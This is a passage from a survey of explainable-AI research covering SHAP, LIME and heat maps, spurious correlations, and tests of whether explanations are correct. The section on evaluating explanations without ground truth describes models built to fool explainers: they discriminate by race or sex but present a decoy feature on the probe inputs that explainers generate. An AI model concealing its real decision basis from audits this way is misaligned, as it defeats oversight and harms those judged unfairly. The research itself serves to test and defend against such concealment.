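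Their second test simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The explanation that shares credit among correlated features was better here because it found more of the 40. The model used only some genes from each correlated group, but a biologist wants to know about all the genes that might matter.

*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) takes a similar position, preferring one calculation for explaining a model and another for explaining the system it belongs to. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) disagrees, arguing that scores that allow for correlations are true to both. It also splits each score into a direct effect through the model and an indirect effect through related features. This split seems more useful than the argument over what to call the scores. Chen and colleagues' mortality model never received body mass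 index, so the direct part of that feature's score would be zero and the whole score would be indirect.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method meant to remove suppressors from explanations while staying close to the model. PatternLocal takes the simple formula that LIME fits around one input and measures how each feature varies with the formula's output among similar training examples. It uses this output instead of the true labels so that the result explains the model rather than the task.

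Part of the disagreement is about the word "use". In the six-case example, when the noise rises by 2, x₁ and x₂ both rise by 2 and the output stays the same. The output is therefore unrelated to x₂ across the data, and Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model "uses" x₂ at all. The answer depends on whether x₂ can change without x₁ changing. In undisturbed data it can't, but a faulty sensor or a mistaken entry can change x₂ alone.

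A lookup can handle this by counting the two features together. A search for patients with both readings near 135 and small breakfasts would show that nearly all have diabetes, although a search for small breakfasts alone would show nothing unusual.

### Features that matter only in combination

Even two features that are both unrelated to the label can determine it completely. Take 400 made-up film reviews, with 100 each of "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". The first and last kinds are positive. A review is therefore negative if it contains exactly one of the words "not" and "bad", a relation called exclusive or. The counts are:

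| Pattern | Reviews that contain it | Of these, positive | Label share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| "bad" | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| "not" and "bad" | 100 | 100 | 100% |

A model that classifies all 400 reviews correctly from these two words must use both. For "not bad", SHAP would give each word half the credit. A user who looked up each highlighted word separately would find a label share of 50% for both, and might reject a prediction that the data fully support.

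The example is also awkward for the statistical association property, since that requirement, taken literally, forbids an explanation from highlighting either word. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such interactions, and Martin and Haufe agree that single-feature importance is not enough. (Their own illustration multiplies two features coded as 0 and 1, but each of those is informative by itself. It works if the codes are −1 and +1.)

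Gjølbye and colleagues built a problem that combines an exclusive or with a suppressor. Two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, determine the label, which is +1 if they have the same sign and −1 otherwise. The model sees three features:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

A model can recover the label from the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). None of the three features is associated with the label on its own, so a test based on single-feature counts would reject them all. LIME, a version of SHAP and plain gradients all assigned x₃ substantial importance. PatternLocal assigned it almost none, while still assigning importance to x₁ and x₂.

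Looking up pairs of words solves the problem for "not bad", but a vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million pairs, most of them too rare for a useful count. Checking only the pairs among the highlighted words is more practical, since ten words form 45 pairs. Looking up pairs doesn't help if the label depends on an exclusive or of three features, because every pair then has a label share of 50% too.

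### When attention follows the counts

There is a setting in which theory predicts that a model will use the words with the most one-sided counts. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, studied attention, the mechanism that lets language models give some words more weight than others. Their simple model classifies a text of T words as positive or negative by a weighted vote:

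f = q₁(E₁·v) + q₂(E₂·v) + … + q_T(E_T·v)

E₁ is the first word's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word, and E₁·v is the word's score for "positive". The attention weights q add up to 1, and each word's weight is proportional to exp(p·E), where E is that word's embedding. Training adjusts p and the embeddings, while v stays fixed.

For each word s, Wu and colleagues define a signed frequency:

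α_s = (occurrences in positive texts − occurrences in negative texts) / (total number of words)

They prove that a single training step shifts each word's embedding along v by an amount roughly proportional to α_s. If a word occurs at most once per text, the numerator of α_s is the word's support times (2 × label share − 1). For the three review patterns from earlier sections, the numerator is 32 for A (36 positive reviews out of 40), 2 for B (2 out of 2) and 180 for C (540 out of 900). The first step therefore favours C, which is common but only weakly associated with the label.

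The main theorem assumes that every text contains exactly one word that occurs only with that text's label, and that all other words are equally common in positive and negative texts. After the first step, the embeddings stay fixed while p continues to train. If p settles into a stable direction, then with high probability the word that occurs with only one label receives the most attention in each text, though an uninformative word may tie with it unless a further condition holds.

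The technical conditions are far from practice. Even for two texts of two words each, one condition requires embeddings with more than 10⁴⁴ numbers, whereas real models use hundreds or thousands. The experiments are more relevant, because Wu and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models on film reviews and on Yelp reviews of businesses without freezing any parameters. Words that occurred mostly in positive reviews pushed the prediction strongly towards positive, and words that occurred mostly with one label, whether positive or negative, got more attention.

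This gives some reason to expect that a small attention model will use patterns with high label shares. That expectation doesn't extend to every model, as the BERT and RoBERTa results on sentence pairs showed. Wu and colleagues also note that their theory covers only how often single words occur. In the "not bad" example, α is zero for both words.

### Well-supported but spurious patterns

A prediction may deserve no trust even when the pattern is associated with the label and the model uses it. "Posting" was a spurious pattern, one that goes with a label in the training data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of "Spielberg", which tends to occur in positive film reviews because many of the director's films are good. If he makes a bad one, a classifier that relies on his name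 may get the reviews wrong.

Suppose "Spielberg" and "wonderful" each occur in 120 reviews, of which 108 are positive. Every measure based on these counts, including label share, lift and the z-statistic, will be the same for both words. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as the words around them, data from another source or knowledge of films.

To estimate a word's effect on the label, Wang and Culotta matched each sentence containing the word with the most similar context that lacked it, then averaged the differences between the paired labels. "It's refreshing to see a movie that…" was positive, while its match with "rare" in place of "refreshing" was negative, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. A sentence about Spielberg's direction and its match about Kevin's direction were both positive, so that pair gives no evidence that "Spielberg" matters.

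Good matches don't always exist, so Wang and Culotta combined this estimate with measures of how close the matches were. They trained a second classifier on 200 to 300 words that people had marked as spurious or genuine. On four datasets of reviews and online comments, it separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.82. The contexts contain useful information that the counts lack, but the classifier still needed human labels to learn the distinction.

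Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, searched for spurious features in ImageNet. For each of its 1,000 classes, they took the five inner neurons that contributed most to a network's score. People looked at the images that activated each neuron most strongly and judged whether it responded to the object or to something else. They judged 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs spurious, across 357 classes.

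The same neuron could be spurious for one class and not for another. A neuron that responded to flowers was a proper reason to predict "daisy" but a spurious reason to predict "monarch butterfly". Flowers may well be common in the training images of both classes, so counting them would not have revealed the difference.

Wang and colleagues sorted the images of each affected class by how strongly its spurious neurons responded. Otters in water ranked near the top and otters on land near the bottom. All 89 models they tested were less accurate overall on the bottom images, and mostly the same classes had the largest gaps across models. This suggests that the training data affect the gaps more than the training method does. For some classes, models were more accurate on the bottom images, because the spurious feature was even more strongly associated with another class.

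A lookup normally starts from training examples that contain the pattern, but finding examples that have the label without the pattern is also useful. If the label is "otter" and the pattern is water, a training set with hardly any otters on land gives little evidence that the model can recognise an otter without water.

Sometimes a well-supported pattern comes from a mistake in preparing the data. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) predicted whether students would answer exercises correctly, using features that included each student's accuracy over the previous ten answers. One version of their dataset listed an exercise that tested several skills once per skill, with the same result each time. About 38% of the rows were such copies, so a student's "previous" answers often included the answer to be predicted.

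This feature alone separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.965 on the copies and 0.674 on the first appearance of each answer. The association would also have held in held-out data with the same duplicates, but a real student's next answer has no earlier copy. Padi and colleagues noticed the problem because the AUC was far too high for a summary of earlier behaviour. A suspiciously strong association is worth investigating before anyone relies on it.

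### Whether explanations reveal patterns nobody suspects

In the examples with headers and snow, somebody recognised that the highlighted feature was irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help when the user doesn't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, then trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They counted a network as dependent on the addition if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of predictions to that class, and as normal if it switched less than 10%.

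Heat maps for the dependent networks usually highlighted the tag if it was in the image, though they did poorly with blur. Heat maps for normal networks also highlighted the tag, even though those networks were ignoring it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal networks' heat maps with an ideal one that marks only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. For the hand X-rays, the four methods scored between 0.46 and 0.61.

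They also compared heat maps of dependent and normal networks on untagged images, since a user may never see a tagged one. For the hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39, so the heat maps differed. But a user normally has only one network and can't make this comparison.

The most direct evidence comes from 200 people who rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that depended on a spurious pattern, the median ratings were:

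| Explanation | No warning about spurious patterns | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of chosen concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but the only group that clearly rejected the faulty classifier had a warning and a method that tests concepts chosen in advance. Showing influential training images, the method closest to a training-data lookup, led to a median of 3 for both normal and faulty classifiers, so it didn't help people tell them apart.

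A newer experiment raises doubts about heat maps even when the pattern is plainly visible. In a well-known case from 2019, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that went with one class of pictures, and researchers took this as evidence that the network relied on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, checked whether a heat map would have highlighted the watermark anyway. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 of dogs under three conditions:

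- the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats;
- it was on half of each;
- it was on none of the pictures.

Of the training pictures with the watermark, 80% were therefore labelled "dog" in the first condition and 50% in the second. Clark and colleagues then applied five heat-map methods to test pictures with and without the watermark, and divided the average importance of the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. In all three conditions, this ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it. In a comparison of the first two conditions, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 61–70% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2–3%.

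Contrast and brightness seem to matter more. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, which left the pictures themselves unchanged. Two of the methods then gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it.

Some of the highlighting may still have been accurate. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on pictures that had them, so the watermark affected their predictions. The networks in the second condition may have learned to subtract the watermark from the animal beneath it, which would make the watermark a suppressor. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether each score was positive or negative, so their measure can't show whether a watermark counted for or against "dog".

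Changing the test pictures showed the difference more clearly than the heat maps did. Networks from the first condition had an AUC of 0.92 on pictures with the same imbalance, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks from the second condition scored 0.89 on both.

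## Measuring the correctness of explanations without ground truth

Clark and colleagues knew which pictures had a watermark because they had added it themselves. Nobody has such knowledge about ordinary data. A mushroom dataset may record which mushrooms are poisonous, but not which features a classifier uses to recognise them.

In *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021) trained a random forest to separate poisonous from edible mushrooms, and it reached an AUC of 0.98. LIME and SHAP disagreed about the most important feature for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms, and nothing in the data could show which method was right.

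The missing ground truth is a known answer to which features mattered, called ground-truth importance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of this term: the features responsible for the label in the world, and the features that influenced the model's prediction. For example, a mushroom's smell might matter in the first sense while the model relies on the colour of its cap. An explanation of the model should be judged against the features that influenced its prediction.

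Experts can supply only the first kind of answer, as chemists do with their alerts for mutagenicity, and sometimes not even that. For example, a neural network can predict diabetes from a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but doctors don't yet know what in the signal indicates the disease. Researchers have therefore devised several substitutes for the missing answer.

### Deleting the highlighted features

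If a model relies on certain features, removing them should change its predictions more than removing others. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, tested SHAP and LIME this way on six models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies goes by air or by land and sea. They replaced the five highest-ranked features with their averages from the training data and measured the change in the predicted probability. In a second version, they replaced each feature with a value drawn at random from the training data:

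| Features replaced | Change with averages | Predictions reversed with averages | Change with random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five from SHAP | 18.3 points | 22.5% | 19.3 points |
| Top five from LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% | 17.9 points |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 5.2% | 5.9 points |

Both methods clearly find features that affect the models. The second version was necessary because 43 of the 47 features are yes-or-no columns, such as whether the shipment goes to Zambia. About 7% of shipments do, so the column's average is 0.07, a value no real shipment has. A model may react to such an input because it is strange, not because important information is missing.

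Random values keep every column at 0 or 1, but they can still produce shipments unlike any in the training data. For example, if the Zambia column of a shipment to Zambia changes to 0, the shipment has no destination.

Deletion can also miss redundant features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" if either of two features is present. When both are present, deleting one doesn't change the answer, so the first feature deleted looks irrelevant.

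Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that the test resembles the methods it is supposed to judge. If a test alters inputs the same way LIME does, LIME will do well on it almost by definition.

They demonstrated the danger with models built to deceive. These models judge real people by race or sex but use an irrelevant decoy feature when given the kind of artificial input that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explanation names the decoy. A good test should score an explanation that names race or sex above one that names the decoy. Across ten such models, a test that altered the most important feature failed for three, and a test that altered the unimportant ones failed for seven.

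### Retraining on what remains

A retraining test deletes the highlighted features from the whole dataset and trains a new model on the result. If accuracy falls a lot, the features were important. The altered inputs are familiar to the new model because it was trained on inputs like them.

But the new model may use different features from the model being explained. Suppose two features are equally informative and the original model uses only the first. An explainer correctly highlights that feature, the test deletes it, and the new model learns to use the second instead. Accuracy stays the same, so the test wrongly rejects a correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection too.

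Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, describe another flaw: the positions of the deleted features can give away the label. For example, an explainer might always highlight the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one. After the test deletes those words, a new model could label every review correctly from the position of the gap.

They therefore prefer to train a single substitute model on inputs with random parts hidden, so that it can't learn any one explainer's pattern of selection. They show this model only the 1% of each input that an explainer ranks highest, then 2%, and so on, and average the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true label. When the task was to detect a fault in the heart's electrical conduction from heart recordings, the average was −0.069 for Grad-CAM, −0.097 for SHAP and −0.130 for SmoothGrad, which averages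 the gradient over noisy copies of the input. These correspond to typical probabilities of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.88.

The test barely distinguished the methods on hospital notes, where the task was to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. All the typical probabilities were 0.53 or 0.54, and guessing would give 0.50.

A high score shows only that the highlighted features help a substitute model predict the true label. The original model might not have used them.

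### Strings with a known rule

Another approach is to make data for which the answer is known in advance. Yalcin and colleagues generated strings of symbols from a grammar, a set of rules for building strings out of smaller pieces. In their simplest example, each string consists of four blocks of two digits, and its label is positive if the same block occurs more than twice:

- 11 00 00 00 is positive, and the last six digits are the explanation;
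- 11 00 01 10 is negative, because no block is repeated.

The important digits are in different places in different strings, so an explainer can't succeed by always choosing the same positions. If the true explanation has six digits, the explainer's score is the fraction of its six highest-ranked digits that belong to the true explanation.

Yalcin and colleagues trained random forests on strings from many larger grammars. SHAP's scores were on average 37% higher than LIME's. Both methods tended to do better when the forest was more accurate, with correlations of 0.62 for SHAP and 0.46 for LIME.

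This correlation points to a weakness in the test. The rule determines the labels, but a forest that makes many mistakes has probably not learned the rule. It may be using other digits, and a faithful explanation of that forest would then get a low score.

### Datasets in which only one feature can help

Zhou and colleagues closed this gap by making it impossible for a model to succeed without the planted feature:

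1. They took photographs of two bird species and gave them new labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict the label.
2. They altered the pictures that had received one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image.
3. They trained a network on the result and kept it only if its test accuracy was above 95%.

A network can't reach that accuracy by luck on 200 test pictures, so it must be using the alteration. Seventy of the 100 networks passed. For these networks, an ideal heat map would place all the importance inside the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods, placing an average of 69% of the importance inside regions that covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a random heat map.

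The results depended heavily on the type of alteration, and the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can rely on an absence, as with the missing red square in the sheep pictures. So if one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, Zhou and colleagues count both places as correct.

Random labels matter because a model doesn't necessarily use a planted feature. An earlier benchmark placed dogs and birds on different backgrounds and treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could also classify well from the animals alone.

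GECOBench builds the expected explanation into its text. Each sentence has a male and a female version that differ only in words such as "he" and "she", so only those words can help a classifier tell them apart. But a sentence may contain several such words, and a classifier might need only one.

An explainer that misses an obvious planted feature is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but one that finds it may still fail on a real model, which combines many weak clues.

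### Removing parts and measuring the model

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take their ground truth from the model and not from the rule behind the data. They build on FunnyBirds, an earlier collection of cartoon birds assembled from parts such as wings, beaks and tails. The importance of a part is the change in the model's output when that part disappears:

importance of the wings = f(bird) − f(bird without wings)

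The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings resembles images the model was trained on, which avoids the main problem with deletion tests. The model's accuracy also matters little, since the test measures what the model does, right or wrong.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then turned the outlines of the silhouettes into time series. They also made tables with three columns of numbers. They tested nine explanation methods, though not all on every kind of data, and measured how far each method's division of importance overlapped with the true one. A score of 1 is perfect:

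| Data | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 0.38 (DeepLIFT and integrated gradients) | 0.29 (LIME) |
| Time series | 0.52 (RISE) | 0.01 (Kernel SHAP) |
| Tables | 0.98 (gradient) | 0.56 (LIME) |

RISE hides random parts of the input and records the effect, DeepLIFT compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input, and Kernel SHAP is the version of SHAP that works with any model.

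The gradient's near-perfect score is unsurprising because the gradient is almost the same as the "true" importance used to judge it. For the tables, the true importance of a column is the change in output when its value drops by a hundredth of its range, and the gradient measures how fast the output responds to a tiny change. Kernel SHAP, which scored 0.60 on the tables, measures how far a column's actual value moves the prediction from a reference point. Its lower score may reflect this different definition of importance rather than an error.

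The choice of measure also affects which method looks best. LIME had the lowest overlap on silhouettes but was the best at ranking important places above random ones, with an AUC of 0.93. It divides the picture into segments and easily identifies the empty background as unimportant, but it is poor at picking out which parts of the bird matter.

### AXE

Rawal and colleagues propose a test that needs neither artificial inputs nor a planted answer. They call it AXE, and it works on tables:

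1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Ignore all the other columns in the dataset.
3. Find the k examples most similar to the input on those n features.
4. Look up the model's predictions for these neighbours and take the majority.
5. Check whether the majority matches the model's prediction for the input.

The explainer's score is the fraction of inputs for which they match. This is very close to looking up how often a highlighted pattern appears with the same label, except that AXE uses the model's predictions instead of the true labels.

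In one example, a network predicted that a patient had diabetes, and four methods explained the prediction differently. With five neighbours, the scores were 1.0 for SHAP, 0.8 for integrated gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for the gradient. Most of the patients who were similar on the features the gradient ranked highest had received the opposite prediction.

AXE also gave the right answer for all ten deceptive models. Explanations that named race or sex scored between 0.96 and 1.00, while those that named a decoy scored between 0.68 and 0.77. The deception failed because AXE uses only real examples, and the models based their predictions for those examples on race or sex.

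On real data, the decoys still score surprisingly high, even though the predictions did not use them. On one dataset, explanations that named some other unused feature scored about 0.79. An AXE score therefore means little without an irrelevant feature's score for comparison.

AXE measures how strongly a feature is associated with the model's predictions, not whether the model uses it. Suppose "Posting" and "Host" always occurred together in the newsgroup messages and the classifier used only "Posting". AXE would give both words the same score because either word would give the same neighbours. It would also give a low score to a suppressor variable scored on its own, even if the model needed it.

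### Agreement between models

An explanation might seem more trustworthy if several models give the same one. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* measures this agreement by calculating the rank correlation between the SHAP scores of each pair of models that make the same prediction for an input. The input's agreement score is the average over all pairs.

The study used five models on each of 24 datasets, with average accuracies between 79% and 83%. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89.2% of the time when they had a high score, but only 34.1% of the time when they had a low score.

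One example with a low agreement score (0.38) is a defendant whom all five models classified as likely to reoffend. XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, gave the most weight to previous convictions, while logistic regression gave the most to age.

Two explanations with low agreement may both be correct, because the models may work differently. Logistic regression adds up separate contributions from each feature, while decision trees can also learn that a feature matters only in combination with another. In the freight study, SHAP passed the deletion test for every model, but two models typically shared only about three of their top five features. Balfaqih and Arief conclude that the models really rely on different features.

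High agreement doesn't prove correctness either. Four of the five models in the larger study were built from decision trees, and these agreed with each other much more (an average correlation of 0.68) than with logistic regression (0.42). All five also learned from the same data, so they could all rely on something like "Posting". That would make the explanation stable across models without making the predictions reliable.

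### Class-specificity as a test of correctness

An explanation can look correct when checked against the training data without being correct. For example, an explainer may highlight "superb" for positive reviews and "tedious" for negative ones, and counts of the training data may show that these words are typical of those labels.

But an explainer can pass this test without examining the model, using only a table of label shares from the training data. When the model predicts "positive", the explainer highlights the words in the review with the highest label share for "positive". Its highlights are as class-specific as possible, and they differ between labels.

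These explanations can also be completely wrong. Suppose one classifier judges reviews by the word "superb" and another by the number of exclamation marks. Both label "A superb cast and a deeply moving story!" as positive. If "deeply moving" has the highest label share, the explainer highlights that phrase for both classifiers, although neither uses it.

Several of the tests above would not expose this explainer:

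| Test | Likely result for the explainer that ignores the model |
|---|---|
| Label share of the highlights | Perfect |
| Strings from a grammar | Nearly perfect, given enough strings |
| Only the planted feature predicts the label | Nearly perfect |
| Agreement between models | Perfect, because every model gets the same explanation |
| AXE | High if the model is accurate |
| Deletion | Low if the model doesn't use the highlighted features |
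| Removing parts and measuring the model | Low if the model doesn't use the highlighted parts |

The grammar test is the clearest case. Yalcin and colleagues call an explanation of a positive string correct if every string in the dataset with the explanation's digits in the same places is also positive. This definition requires a label share of 100% and doesn't involve the classifier.

In the altered bird pictures, only the watermark is associated with the label, so a lookup would find it and beat SHAP's 69%. Its answer would be right for the networks that passed the accuracy check, but it would give the same answer for a network that had learned nothing. AXE would fail to detect this more often for more accurate models, because their predictions are nearly the same as the true labels.

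The general fault of these tests is that they can give the same explanation a good score whichever model made the prediction. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, make this criticism of tests that compare explanations with a fixed answer for each input. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well.) Two models can recognise the same object in a photograph from different pixels, but an explainer scores no higher on such a test for showing the difference.

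A simple precaution is to run the explainer on a second model that is known to work differently, or on an untrained one. If the highlights stay the same, they don't describe the model. Changed highlights don't prove that the explainer is faithful, but this check would rule out the table of label shares.

Class-specificity also penalises faithful explanations. Word overlap has a low label share, so an explainer that correctly reported the sentence-pair models' reliance on it would score lower than one that reported the "always"/"never" pattern, which neither model used.

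### Highlights that favour the chosen label

Even an explainer that examines the model can make a label look better supported than it is. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM explain one label at a time, usually the predicted one. Features that count against that label get low or negative scores, so a user who keeps only the highest-scoring features won't see them.

Jethani and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the model is as good as possible. Their example has two features and three labels, which we can call A, B and C. The first feature, x₁, is 1 in 80% of cases, and the second, x₂, is 1 in half of them. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the label is always A. Otherwise A has a probability of 50%, and B and C have 25% each. The best prediction is therefore always A. The explainer in the proof highlights x₁ when it is 1, and x₂ when x₁ is 0:

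| x₁ | x₂ | Frequency | Highlight | Probability of A given both features | Probability of A given only the highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | x₁ = 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | x₁ = 1 | 100% | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | x₂ = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | x₂ = 0 | 50% | 90% |

In the first row, the true probability of A is 50%, but a user who sees only the highlight would estimate it at 75%. The gap is wider in the last row.

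A lookup in the training data would also give the values in the final column. In a large training set, 75% of the examples with x₁ = 1 have the label A, so the highlighted pattern would have a label share of 75%. That count would be accurate, but the prediction would be no better than a coin toss. The lookup fails in the same way on the film review with "not even a superb cast".

The proof shows that an explainer can have this effect, not that LIME or SHAP always does. Jethani and colleagues found signs of a related problem in practice. When they made explanations for the true label, the substitute model often predicted that label better from the highlighted parts than from the whole input, on all three of their medical datasets. The choice of highlights had revealed information about the label that the input itself did not contain, which they call label leakage.

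A hypothetical hospital note that includes "denies chest pain" illustrates the danger. If the highlight omits "denies", a patient with a 55% chance of readmission might appear to have an 80% chance.

The proposed remedy is to score features by how well they preserve the probabilities of all the labels together, so a highlight that made label A look more certain than it is would lose points. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a version of SHAP with this change scored −1.008 in the test with hidden parts, compared with −1.461 for ordinary SHAP. These scores correspond to typical probabilities for the true label of about 0.36 and 0.23. On the hospital notes, however, LIME and ordinary SHAP did as well as the modified version or slightly better.

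Someone with only an ordinary explainer can request an explanation for the second most likely label and look up those features too. Jethani and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect users to do this for every possible label, but two are manageable. They also note that explaining a single label is useful for some purposes, such as finding which chemical groups make a molecule effective against bacteria.

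### How much correctness people need

Small differences in correctness may not matter to the people who use explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Their 200 participants had to predict how an AI would classify a curve, given a heat map that showed where to look. Each curve was a random wiggle with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B), and other peaks and valleys of similar size made the added one hard to spot.

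There was no real AI in the experiment, so Baer and colleagues knew exactly which part of the curve determined each answer. They gave some participants a fully correct heat map and shifted it sideways for others, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the right part. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50%:

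| Correctness of the heat map | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. The last step from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because participants were already close to guessing.

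Participants were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heat maps, some predicted the AI very well and others stayed near 50% accuracy. With less correct heat maps, fewer people succeeded, and at 70% and 55% correctness nobody got more than 15 of the 20 curves right.

A correct highlight was therefore not enough for many participants. It showed them where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. Looking up examples with the same highlighted feature might help with that, although the study didn't test it.

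The experiment covers only one kind of error, slightly misplaced highlights. An explanation that leaves out the word "not" may do more harm than one that is a few pixels off, even if both count as 85% correct.

Participants also rated the explanations, for example on whether the explanations helped them understand the AI. Higher ratings correlated with more accurate predictions of the AI only when the heat maps were fully correct. In the other groups, people who felt they understood the AI were no better at predicting it, so user satisfaction is not evidence that an explanation is correct.
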